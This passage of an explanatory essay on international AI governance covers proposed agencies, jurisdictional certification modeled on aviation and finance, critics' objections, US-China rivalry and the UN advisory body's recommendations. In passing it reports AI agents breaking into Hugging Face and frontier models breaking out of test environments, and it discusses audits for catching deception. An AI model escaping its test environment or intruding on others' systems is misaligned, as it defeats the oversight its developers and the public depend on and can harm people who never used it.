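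Two weeks later, in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) objected to people who used liability as an argument against regulation. He agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but argued that liability is "pointless" without regulation suited to AI. He had taken a similar position in 2023, when Hawley suggested lawsuits.

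He returned to PBS on September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI. The headline of PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) sums up his view. PBS News Hour Classroom's lesson plan on the interview, *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026), asks students when Marcus thinks the United States should establish independent evaluators, which suggests that he was again calling for national oversight. The following week, he warned that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were also not enough, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

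Marcus's most recent support for international institutions came from his visit to the Vatican. Pope Leo XIV made five points about AI in a speech on October 30, and Marcus wrote that he "fully" endorsed them. The last, which the Pope called perhaps the most urgent, was that people already know many of the right ethical principles and now need institutions, particularly "effective international institutions", to put them into practice. These would need shared standards, independent oversight and ways to hold people accountable.

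Marcus and Reuel had said much the same in 2023. But the Pope spoke only of institutions in general, so Marcus's endorsement does not show whether he would still choose the agency he described in The Economist.

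## How would an AI agency modeled on aviation work?

Marcus and Reuel offered aviation as a softer alternative to the nuclear model, but they did not design an AI version of it. Reuel helped to do that four months later, in the August 2023 paper *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The paper had twelve authors, most at universities and research institutes and two at Microsoft. Marcus was not one of them, so this was a separate project from the IAAI proposal.

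Trager and colleagues called their proposed body the International AI Organization. It would certify countries rather than companies or AI models, which they called jurisdictional certification. They focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. The Economist essay had started from more everyday problems, such as biased hiring. Trager and colleagues thought the same system could also handle those once countries agreed on standards for them.

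### From standards to trade

The scheme has five steps:

1. The organization sets minimum standards, in consultation with national regulators and companies. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketched, every country would have to license large training runs (those above about 10²⁴ calculations, for example), the companies that carry them out, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
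2. Each government writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to companies.
3. The organization audits the government. It checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce it.
4. It certifies the countries that pass, and helps those that ask for help to improve.
5. Other countries restrict trade with the ones that fail. They refuse products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they may also refuse to sell that country chips or models.

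A stricter version would certify only countries that had written the trade restrictions into their own law. Punishing another country usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to someone else. With the restrictions already in law, a government would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them.

### What aviation, shipping and banking contribute

Under the ICAO model, an international body audits governments, and other countries decide how to respond. The United States runs its own program to judge whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards. If the Federal Aviation Administration decides that a government does not, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

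The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also audits its members and cannot punish them itself. According to Trager and colleagues, foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that fails to meet the rules. Ships from countries in good standing may also face inspections and delays if they deal with that country's ports. The rule about AI supply chains would have a similar effect, because a French company that built its product on a model from an uncertified country could lose customers. The stricter version also has a precedent in shipping, where some rules require members to put enforcement into national law.

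The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering and terrorist financing, offers a model for judging countries. Its assessors check a country's laws and whether its authorities achieve 11 specific outcomes. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. An AI audit on this model would fail a country whose regulator never enforced its AI law, even if the law itself was excellent.

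Researchers already attempt something like this on a small scale. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries' rules for AI agents from S down to D, and gives the top grades only to countries whose regulators have taken action. But its information on cross-border enforcement comes from public searches, which can more easily confirm that a rule exists than that it works.

Trager and colleagues cite encouraging figures for two of their models. The share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years, so ICAO deserves only part of the credit. The FATF figures are good evidence that countries will adopt standards under this kind of pressure, but weaker evidence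 that the standards reduce harm, because trends in money laundering are hard to measure, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge.

Accounts differ on where ICAO's influence comes from. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, attributes it to visibility rather than sanctions, because governments must report their departures from a standard and other governments can see them. Trager and colleagues put more weight on market access, citing research that found treaties with a trade component much more likely to achieve their aims. The two probably work together in aviation, because governments can use the public record to decide whose planes to refuse. If visibility alone is enough, though, an AI agency could start with published audits and add trade restrictions later.

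### A developer in a country with weak rules

Suppose a company called Corvus trains a large model in Veria, an imaginary country with almost no AI rules. Corvus wants to use the model in customer-service software that it will sell in Germany and Japan, which have both joined the scheme.

Corvus needs no license in Veria, its home country, so nobody there stops it. The International AI Organization sends auditors to examine Veria's government, not Corvus. They find no licensing law and a regulator with three employees, so the organization refuses to certify Veria. It cannot fine Corvus or force Veria's parliament to pass a law.

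The German and Japanese authorities can do more. They use their own laws to keep Corvus's software off their markets. A Dutch firm drops its plan to build the model into its accounting program, to avoid having an uncertified country in its supply chain. Countries that export advanced chips may refuse Corvus's next order.

Corvus now has a reason to lobby *for* regulation. If it expected to earn 80% of its revenue abroad, having a regulator at home will seem a small burden if it gets those customers back. Veria passes a licensing law and hires more inspectors, and after a second audit the organization certifies the country. Corvus must still get a license from Veria's regulator, which will want to see evaluations of the model's risks.

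In this case, foreign markets and chip suppliers put pressure on Veria's government, largely through Corvus. The organization needs no power over anyone, because importing countries use powers they already have, as with the import restrictions that Ho and colleagues suggested.

For the same reason, Trager and colleagues argue the agency needs no special authority from a treaty. They leave open whether it should be a UN agency, a partnership between governments and companies, or an independent nonprofit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. So even a nonprofit, the form Marcus and Reuel wanted, could run the scheme.

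The example assumes that Corvus needs foreign customers and foreign chips. A company with a huge home market and domestic chips could ignore the arrangement. AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, which has to land somewhere. People can open a foreign chatbot in a browser, and if Corvus released its model as a free download, there would be no sale to block. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that export controls would have to adapt.

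Tracing supply chains would be harder still. Trager and colleagues mention timber certification, in which auditors follow wood from the forest to the shop. A furniture maker generally knows who sold it the wood, but a carmaker may not know which model a supplier's programmer used to write a few lines of code. AI is now so widely used that a ban on all goods involving uncertified AI would be nearly impossible to enforce. A ban covering a short list of products, such as uncertified models and the software that runs on them, would be more practical.

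The restrictions would also have to survive a legal challenge. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions are compatible with world trade rules, which allow measures for safety and national security but not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection of local companies. They admit it is debatable whether those rules cover AI. A country would have a poor case if it banned a rival country's models but accepted models from a friendly country with equally weak regulation.

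### What would the scheme leave out or make harder?

The scheme excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues consider military AI extraordinarily important, but they think arms control would take too long. They also think private companies were developing most of the leading systems. By the estimates they cite, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, and the US government about $3 billion. They expect civilian rules to influence military systems too, which often use civilian technology.

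Exempting military projects is a reasonable place to start, but it creates a loophole. A government could move a risky project under its defense ministry, where auditors would have no right to see it. Governments will be more tempted to do this as the most advanced models become more valuable to armies.

Minimum standards may also be too low, because every participating government has to accept them. Trager and colleagues expect the most agreement on threats to public safety and less on matters such as privacy, where values differ. Countries that want stricter rules could add their own, as they do in aviation, or form a smaller group.

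Most countries' laws still fall far short of even a modest minimum standard. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union and 19 countries that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none of the 19 countries legally required developers to evaluate their models. All 19 would fail an audit today under the licensing standard that Trager and colleagues sketched. The organization could begin with a lower standard or very few members.

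Standards, especially compute thresholds, can also go out of date. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. A private standards body could probably revise its rules faster than a UN agency could, but governments would be less likely to see it as legitimate.

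Secrecy makes it harder to update the standards. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the organization would need to know this to set a sensible threshold, but disclosing it might also inform the company's rivals. Leaving inspections to national regulators helps, because it keeps foreign officials out of the laboratory. Trager and colleagues suggest that, when setting standards, the organization could consider a country's recommendation without hearing the technical reasons for it, much as the IAEA protects the sources of national intelligence. They accept that other countries would find such advice less convincing.

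Poorer countries could suffer most from losing access to chips and markets, and they have the fewest experts to help them pass an audit. Trager and colleagues therefore want the organization to inspect companies on behalf of any government that asks. The government would still impose penalties but would not have to build its own technical agency. ICAO gives its members similar help. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

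This is close to the help CATAI offered with governance-in-a-box, but with a penalty for countries that do not improve. Fairness would also depend on who wrote the standards. Trager and colleagues want board seats for countries with and without frontier AI, but note that powerful states may refuse to join unless they get extra influence, through permanent seats or votes weighted by economic size. A small country could lose trade under rules it had little say in.

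### Who has to join?

The scheme depends more on the size of its members' markets than on the number of members. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, suggest that a few major players could start it and that their trade rules would give others a reason to join. If one or two large markets left, the trade restrictions would hurt outsiders less, and more countries might leave. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade in the stricter version of the scheme.

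*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) stresses that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the most important parts of frontier AI, including chips and cloud computing. A few governments could therefore cover most frontier development, but if any one of them stayed out, a large share would go uncovered. The United States and China matter most, and their rivalry makes it doubtful that either would let the other's markets depend on a shared certificate.

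Governments have tried making trade conditional on good behavior. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2007 American program that let approved buyers, at first in China, import sensitive goods without a separate license each time if they accepted monitoring. But the United States ran that program alone and for its own purposes, whereas under certification it would have to let an international body influence whom its companies may sell to.

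### What would inspectors need?

Jurisdictional certification leaves most of the technical work to national regulators and assumes that they can tell whether a company is following the rules. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), a survey that Reuel co-led, lists technical problems that stand in the way of many possible AI policies, without taking a position on which policies governments should adopt. Several of these problems bear directly on certification.

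The most basic problem is that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one. There are more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the observable universe, so testers have to choose which to try. Two regulators could examine the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions, making it hard for the organization to judge whether either had done its job.

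Outsiders also had too little access to models. Many could only send questions and read the answers, and companies worried that anything more would expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho have since measured how much access matters for different auditing tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of a model's internals it could see.

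In tests on 1,650 simple classifiers, more queries and a larger auditor improved bias estimates more than seeing inside the model did. Inside access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in a false answer. Some access to internal layers was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, but going deeper added little. A regulator might therefore check a hiring tool for bias without seeing inside it, but would need much more access to catch a company that was cheating. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the bias result may not carry over to chatbots.

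The legal right to that access matters as much as the technology. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days working at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. California already had a law on reporting serious AI incidents, but it defined them too narrowly to cover this one. A certification audit that only checked whether a reporting law existed would have missed that gap.

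Reuel and colleagues also asked how to verify that the model a company sells is the one that passed the audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests inside a secure part of a computer that neither the company nor the auditor can tamper with. The hardware would produce a digital certificate for the exact model tested, and users could later check that their answers came from that model. This would help when a model stays fixed, but companies often update their models faster than anyone can audit them.

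*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Reuel and Trager, recommends that audit findings expire automatically when important conditions change. It also defines four levels of confidence in an audit, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the paper describes the top two as not yet feasible. A country could therefore do everything the organization asked and still fail to notice that a developer was lying to the country's regulator.

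Export restrictions need their own enforcement tools. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues wrote that governments could not tell where a chip was after its export, and that smuggling was fairly easy. They suggested estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange signals with trusted servers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six ways for countries to check large-scale AI computing, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how much they would catch. The hardware methods could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress.

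Cooperative companies are already much easier to monitor. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records as usable now and reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Meters inside the chips would be harder to fool, but he cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that putting enough of them into use would take another four years. If chipmakers started now, certified countries would wait until at least mid-2032 for enough meters to be in use.

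## What are the main objections to a single international agency?

On May 9, 2023, three weeks after the Economist essay appeared, Syracuse University finance professor Roger Koppl attacked it in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. Later critics have mostly worried less about free speech than about whether one agency could work or whether rival governments would join it.

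### Who would decide what is false?

Koppl accepted that governments, not the agency, would impose any penalties for misinformation. But the agency's experts would advise those governments, and he thought this advice would be valuable to any ruler who wanted to control speech. A prime minister could punish a critic and say that the agency, not the government, had found the critic's claims false.

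He compared the agency to the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration announced in 2022 and soon disbanded. He also asked who would represent "society at large" in the agency and who would choose those representatives, questions Marcus and Reuel had not answered.

Koppl read more into the essay than it contains. Marcus and Reuel wrote that the agency could ask "how wide-scale spreading of misinformation might be penalised". Koppl quoted this, then warned readers that they would be penalized if "found to have spread misinformation". The second quoted phrase isn't in the essay, and it omits the condition that the spreading be wide-scale. Koppl also left out Marcus and Reuel's plan to begin the technical work by measuring the problem.

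Still, asking how to penalize something largely assumes that somebody should. The danger Koppl described is real in some countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, aim to stop chatbots from producing "fake and harmful information", including content about the "subversion of state power". An agency that wanted China as a member would have to accept this definition, oppose it or avoid the subject.

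Giving the public a say might not protect speech either. FIRE, an American free-speech group, published the results of a survey in 33 countries. In every country, fewer than half of people supported letting AI generate content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. An agency that followed world opinion could restrict speech that most democracies protect. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, expects the battles over what AI may say to be far greater than those over social media.

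The legal scholar Peter Salib offers a partial reply. He argues that a chatbot's output is not protected speech under the First Amendment when no protected speaker is communicating through it. It gets only the weaker protection that American law gives to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. That leaves governments more room to make AI safe, but only in the United States. It also does little to address Koppl's case of a person who shares a false story, because that person is a speaker like any other.

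A better reply is to have the agency measure misinformation but play no part in penalizing it, as long as it does not publish a list of offenders that a government could use to prosecute them. Koppl's objection is a good reason to drop one of the tasks in the essay, but a weak reason to reject the rest, because auditing hiring software and defending computers against AI agents have much less to do with free speech.

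He also objected that the nuclear and aviation agencies have familiar, measurable goals, whereas the users of generative AI are too many and too varied to sign an agreement. The objection about users is easy to answer, because governments signed the Chicago Convention, not airline passengers. The objection about goals is harder to answer, because inspectors can count plane crashes, but nobody has a comparable count for most of the harms Marcus and Reuel listed.

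### What does one body gain, and what does it risk?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at how earlier international bodies had fared. They treat centralization as a matter of degree. For example, countries govern trade mostly through one institution, the World Trade Organization, but spread environmental policy over hundreds of agreements.

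One advantage of a single body is power. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental bodies have no such authority over one another, and their treaties have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch worsened climate change, which another treaty was meant to address. Countries took almost three decades to agree on a fix.

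A single agency would also be cheaper, because five bodies working on AI need five sets of machine-learning experts, who are scarce and expensive. Charities and poorer governments cannot afford to send people to every meeting, so a scattered system tends to favor those who can.

Cihon and colleagues counter that large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. They expect negotiations over AI to be slower than average, because talks on new technology go slowly when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments.

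The rules that keep a central body stable can also make it hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s. If the body fails publicly, it may discredit better proposals that come later, and even if it only becomes useless, governments may cite it as a reason not to create anything else. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". A single agency also gives lobbyists a single target, although rich companies can afford to lobby in several places.

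Marcus and Reuel shared some of this worry, warning that early choices get locked in. A founding agreement could expire after a set period, such as five years, unless its members renewed it. Cihon and colleagues mention such sunset clauses, along with regular renegotiation, as ways to keep an institution flexible. But a powerful member could then threaten to leave at every renewal unless it got something in return.

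The trade-off between broad membership and demanding rules is harder to solve through the agency's design. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change removed most of the legal obligations so that the American president could join without asking the Senate, and the United States joined but later left. Strict rules would probably likewise limit an AI agency to a few members, so it would probably need weak ones to include every country.

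Marcus and Reuel wanted governments and companies to support the agency and the public worldwide to have a say in it, so it would clearly be broad but weak. This matters less if the agency mostly gives advice than if it has to close loopholes.

Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between broad membership and strict rules need not be permanent. The trade and ozone regimes both took in more members and became stricter over time. Trade restrictions like those in Reuel's later certification scheme could speed up this process, which makes them the most promising answer so far, provided the largest markets take part.

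When several international bodies could handle an issue, governments can choose the one that suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries moved the question of intellectual property in trade out of a UN body where poorer countries had influence and eventually into the WTO. But campaigners against landmines also got their ban by leaving a slow forum for a new one. A single AI agency might stop rich countries from moving issues to a body they prefer, but it might also stop campaigners from getting around a slow one.

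Cihon and colleagues remained open to a central agency. They recommended watching whether existing bodies coordinate, avoid contradicting each other, and fill the gaps between them, and centralizing further if they do not. They also warned that arguing about structure may be a mistake, because the underlying problem may be geopolitical.

### Why rivals hold back

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, divide the geopolitical problem into first-order cooperation problems, which exist because states have no government above them, and second-order ones, which come from the poor condition of international institutions.

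Suppose the United States and China would both be safer if neither trained a model above a certain size. Neither can be sure that the other will keep to the limit, and no court can force it to. A country that stops alone falls behind both commercially and militarily, because the same breakthrough often helps in both areas. Each therefore has a reason to continue, even if it would prefer that both stopped.

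Policies meant to gain an advantage then worsen the mistrust. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's progress. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said these controls undermined prospects for cooperation.

Roberts and colleagues note that an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to deal with the main risks, because so few places can build or regulate advanced AI. But in 2024 the EU favored new laws, the United States preferred lighter regulation, and China combined industry self-discipline with targeted rules. Shared principles did little to narrow these differences. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet the EU moved to ban many uses of facial recognition while China allowed systems that recognize ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

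The second kind of problem built up over decades. Many more countries take part in international politics than when the main institutions were founded, and the problems are more complicated, but the institutions have been slow to adapt. Governments have often responded by creating new institutions with overlapping jobs. At least four bodies have worked on technical standards for AI, so a company can choose whichever standards it prefers. Agreements are also easy to ignore. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had since worked with the organization to implement it.

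Roberts and colleagues conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would need unprecedented powers over private companies and a very wide range of issues. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute went further, arguing in 2023 that the nuclear model had already failed. Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen existing institutions. In the short term, they would have the G20, which is more representative than the OECD, give the OECD a mandate to publish indicators of good governance, recommend ways to reduce particular risks, and help countries align their policies. The G20 has already delegated some international tax work to the OECD in this way.

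Critics of a single agency cite climate policy as a precedent. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a meaningful global deal, governments relied more on action by cities, companies and individual countries, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplied the science.

This objection is strong against an inspectorate with sweeping powers, but that is only one of the two models Marcus and Reuel offered. The advice and measurement they described are similar to what Roberts and colleagues want from the OECD. The climate example also supports a central body more than it first seems to, because the cities and companies worked alongside a UN climate convention and a single scientific panel.

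Relying on existing bodies instead has a more serious weakness. If the United States and China do not trust each other enough to build a new agency, moving the talks to an old one will not create that trust. China is also not a member of the OECD. Existing bodies do allow progress on some issues while others are stuck, which may be the best anyone can do while the rivalry lasts.

### Had the search for one agency faded?

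In March 2024, less than a year after OpenAI's founders called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the search for a single institution "has faded". It expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others.

Carnegie saw four jobs for a set of smaller bodies: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits, and protecting collective security. These jobs need different members. A scientific panel benefits from including every country, but a group that shares intelligence about dangerous models may work only among allies. Technology companies belong in only some of the discussions. Smaller bodies can also start with voluntary agreements, without waiting for a treaty.

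The same paper acknowledges two drawbacks of dividing AI governance among several institutions. With nobody in charge, some work gets done twice and some not at all. Countries that dislike one institution can also set up a rival. Carnegie calls cyberspace a cautionary tale, because discord among the major powers left its governance extremely fragmented.

If several bodies shared the work, unclear responsibility would be a serious problem in dealing with the AI agents that worried Marcus and Reuel. Someone in one country could use a model from a second to build an agent that runs on servers in a third and attacks hospitals in a fourth. A standards body, a cybersecurity group and a health agency could each reasonably expect one of the others to deal with it. A single agency with experts on call would at least know that it was responsible.

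Carnegie was broadly right about the mood among policy researchers in early 2024. The UN's advisory body had just published an interim report in which it assumed there would be several institutions. But the idea of one agency persisted, and Altman reportedly still preferred an international regulator in October 2026.

### Are the United States and China closer to an agreement?

For a time the United States and China seemed to be getting closer. China attended Britain's AI summit in November 2023, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, saw "welcome collaboration" between the two countries at the Seoul summit the following May. But she noted in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* that the commitments made in Seoul were voluntary.

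By 2026, cooperation between the US and China looked less likely. In July, the think tank Brookings gave participants in a policy dialogue a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). OpenAI's September plan for international standards also relied on a network that did not include China.

American proposals for a deal with China can be difficult to negotiate because they come alongside calls to restrict China's access to American technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that the United States and China ban dangerous uses such as designing biological weapons, test models before release, and limit how fast AI can take over AI research. They could also agree to pause development if the risks became too high. At the same time, he wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy, a crackdown on copying American models by training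 on their outputs, and better security at American laboratories.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that these two aims conflict. The more China expects the United States to hold it back regardless of what it signs, the less it gains by signing, because a limit on the speed of AI development would then keep it in second place. The institute proposes that the deal itself lift the US restrictions.

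Relaxing US chip controls would give China a reason to agree, but the United States would lose the lead that the controls are meant to protect. Altman's 2023 idea of using chips as leverage has the same flaw, because it can work on China only if the United States is willing to relax those controls.

On this evidence, a broad agency that includes both countries looks less likely than it did in 2024. The evidence is fairly thin, because summits reveal little about private talks, and relations could improve quickly if an AI system caused a disaster that frightened both governments. A narrow deal on something like biological weapons is more plausible, since neither side gains when terrorists get them. But a deal in which two rivals police each other would not create the neutral, global body that Marcus and Reuel wanted, and other countries would have no vote in it.

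### The case for a global body in September 2026

Supporters of international control were nonetheless more insistent in autumn 2026 than they had been for some time. On September 7, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that everyone acknowledged the need to govern AI, "but where is the action?" He said delay benefited only the huge technology companies and those around them (New Vision, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief*, 2026). He also called for agreed international limits on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

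A week later he wrote in an open letter that companies' voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". The letter came after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments, and after a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic issued a public warning, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

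Türk's argument is a good answer to Koppl, though Türk wasn't addressing him. Koppl assumed that experts with power will eventually abuse it. Türk said that a handful of men already hold almost unlimited power over AI. If so, Koppl's assumption ought to apply to them too. A libertarian could reply that customers can leave a company whose chatbot they dislike. That is true of a biased chatbot, but it doesn't help someone whose computer an escaped AI agent has broken into, because that person may never have been a customer.

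In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in TIME on September 17, 2026, Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü is a Turkish diplomat who used to run the international chemical weapons watchdog.

Rivals can cooperate on international oversight, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they both joined the IAEA during the Cold War. But the IAEA needed decades to get its stronger powers, and Cihon and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's response to the 2009 flu pandemic as a case of undue corporate influence. Countries also created separate agencies for nuclear material and disease, each with its own kind of expert. That history is a better argument for an international body for the most dangerous AI than for one that also has to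 deal with hiring software.

Robinson has backed more than one arrangement. She chaired the Elders, a group of former leaders, when it called for an international AI safety body in May 2023, and she repeated the call after the Seoul summit. After the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, she and the other Elders also welcomed a "connecting role" for the UN among many institutions. The two positions are compatible because the UN could connect a specialized safety body with other institutions.

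World leaders discussed the theme at the UN later that month. Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcoming the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but saying the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

A new treaty organization is one of the slowest things governments can create, so urgency is a reason to choose something faster. Governments that accept Türk's and Robinson's warnings would probably do better to give one pressing job, such as investigating AI agents that escape from tests, to a small group of willing countries, and let others join once the arrangement works.

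## What have the UN and governments set up since 2023?

The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where all 193 members can discuss AI policy, but it has no AI agency. Neither has the power to inspect companies. Governments acting outside the UN have mostly relied on what AI companies would agree to.

### Guterres and the nuclear model

On June 12, 2023, eight weeks after the Economist essay appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he "would be favorable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today", according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Jamaica Observer's *UN chief calls for coordinated global action on disinformation* (2023) reported that the IAEA was an attractive model because it is based on knowledge and has some regulatory powers.

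He added that "only member states can create it", Seed Daily reported. The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can appoint advisers, but he cannot found an agency with powers over governments or companies, so he began with an advisory group.

There is no evidence that the essay influenced Guterres. OpenAI's founders had proposed a body like the IAEA three weeks before he spoke, and in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres (2023) said the alarm about AI was loudest from the developers who designed it. He had first proposed an advisory group on AI in 2020.

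He did share one of Marcus's worries, that talk of future dangers would draw attention away from present ones. At the press conference, which was mainly about lies and hatred online, he warned that alarm over AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing. He promised a code of conduct for governments, technology companies and advertisers, which the UN published a year later as a set of voluntary principles.

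### Thirty-nine advisers and seven recommendations

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on October 26, 2023, for 12 months. According to the United Nations, the body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, much the same mix Marcus and Reuel wanted for their agency. But the members spoke only for themselves and could only give advice.

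The UN advisers' interim report, in December 2023, set out five principles for any new institution and the functions it might need to perform. The principles were that AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop alongside rules on data, work through a network of many participants, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The advisers then held 18 sessions on particular issues with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions.

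The United Nations (2024) released *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of its High-level Advisory Body on AI, on September 19, 2024. The advisory body (2024) called existing arrangements a "patchwork", the word Marcus and Reuel had used, but was more concerned about who had been left out. It looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none. These included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, but no country from its 29-member Western group.

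They also found that four of the main standards organizations had together adopted 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but that "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" still had no agreed definitions. This is a problem for anyone auditing a chatbot for bias, because the same results can pass under one definition of fairness and fail under another.

The advisers made seven recommendations:

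1. An international scientific panel would publish a yearly report on AI's abilities and risks, shorter reports every quarter on uses that serve the public, and special reports when new risks appear.
2. Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, and identify gaps.
4. A network of training centers would teach public officials to govern AI, and give researchers access to computing power and data.
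5. A global fund would help pay for computing, data and testing tools in countries that lack them.
6. A data framework would set common principles for the data used to train AI.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and report to the Secretary-General.

The network and the fund come closest to what Marcus's center, CATAI, had planned, because they would have supported training for officials and testing tools for use in any country. The UN version had a better chance of lasting because it would not depend on one or two philanthropists, but governments and companies would need to pay for it.

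The advisers thought it unrealistic to promise poorer countries the most advanced computing. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, and the advisers knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million renting computers for a single three-month training run. They suggested using the money for small and medium-sized models instead, for example to train farmers in their own languages.

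The UN's advisers also proposed a "distributed-CERN" for AI, a network of centers in different regions that would share computing time and expertise. Marcus had wanted his CERN for research that companies neglected, whereas the advisers mainly wanted more countries to be able to use and build AI. A network of small centers would suit that purpose well but would be less useful for studying the most advanced models, which need far more computing power.

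None of the seven recommendations would have given the UN power over companies. Even in the dialogue, reporting serious AI incidents would be voluntary for governments.

### Why did the advisers stop short of an agency?

The advisers preferred a network of existing bodies, connected by a small office, for two main reasons. They did not know whether AI would turn out very well or very badly, and they were aware of how hard it is to build large international institutions.

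But they wrote that "if or when risks become more acute", AI might need an institution that could monitor and verify what developers do, enforce rules, provide remedies for harm and respond to emergencies. They pointed out that the world wars had led to the modern international system, and that ever more powerful weapons had led to agreements limiting their spread.

This is a reasonable reading of history, and the IAEA's powers grew in much the same way after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. But if governments wait for a disaster before they start negotiating, and then take as long as they did over the IAEA, they will have no agency for the first three or four years after the disaster. They could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on what kind of event would trigger negotiations.

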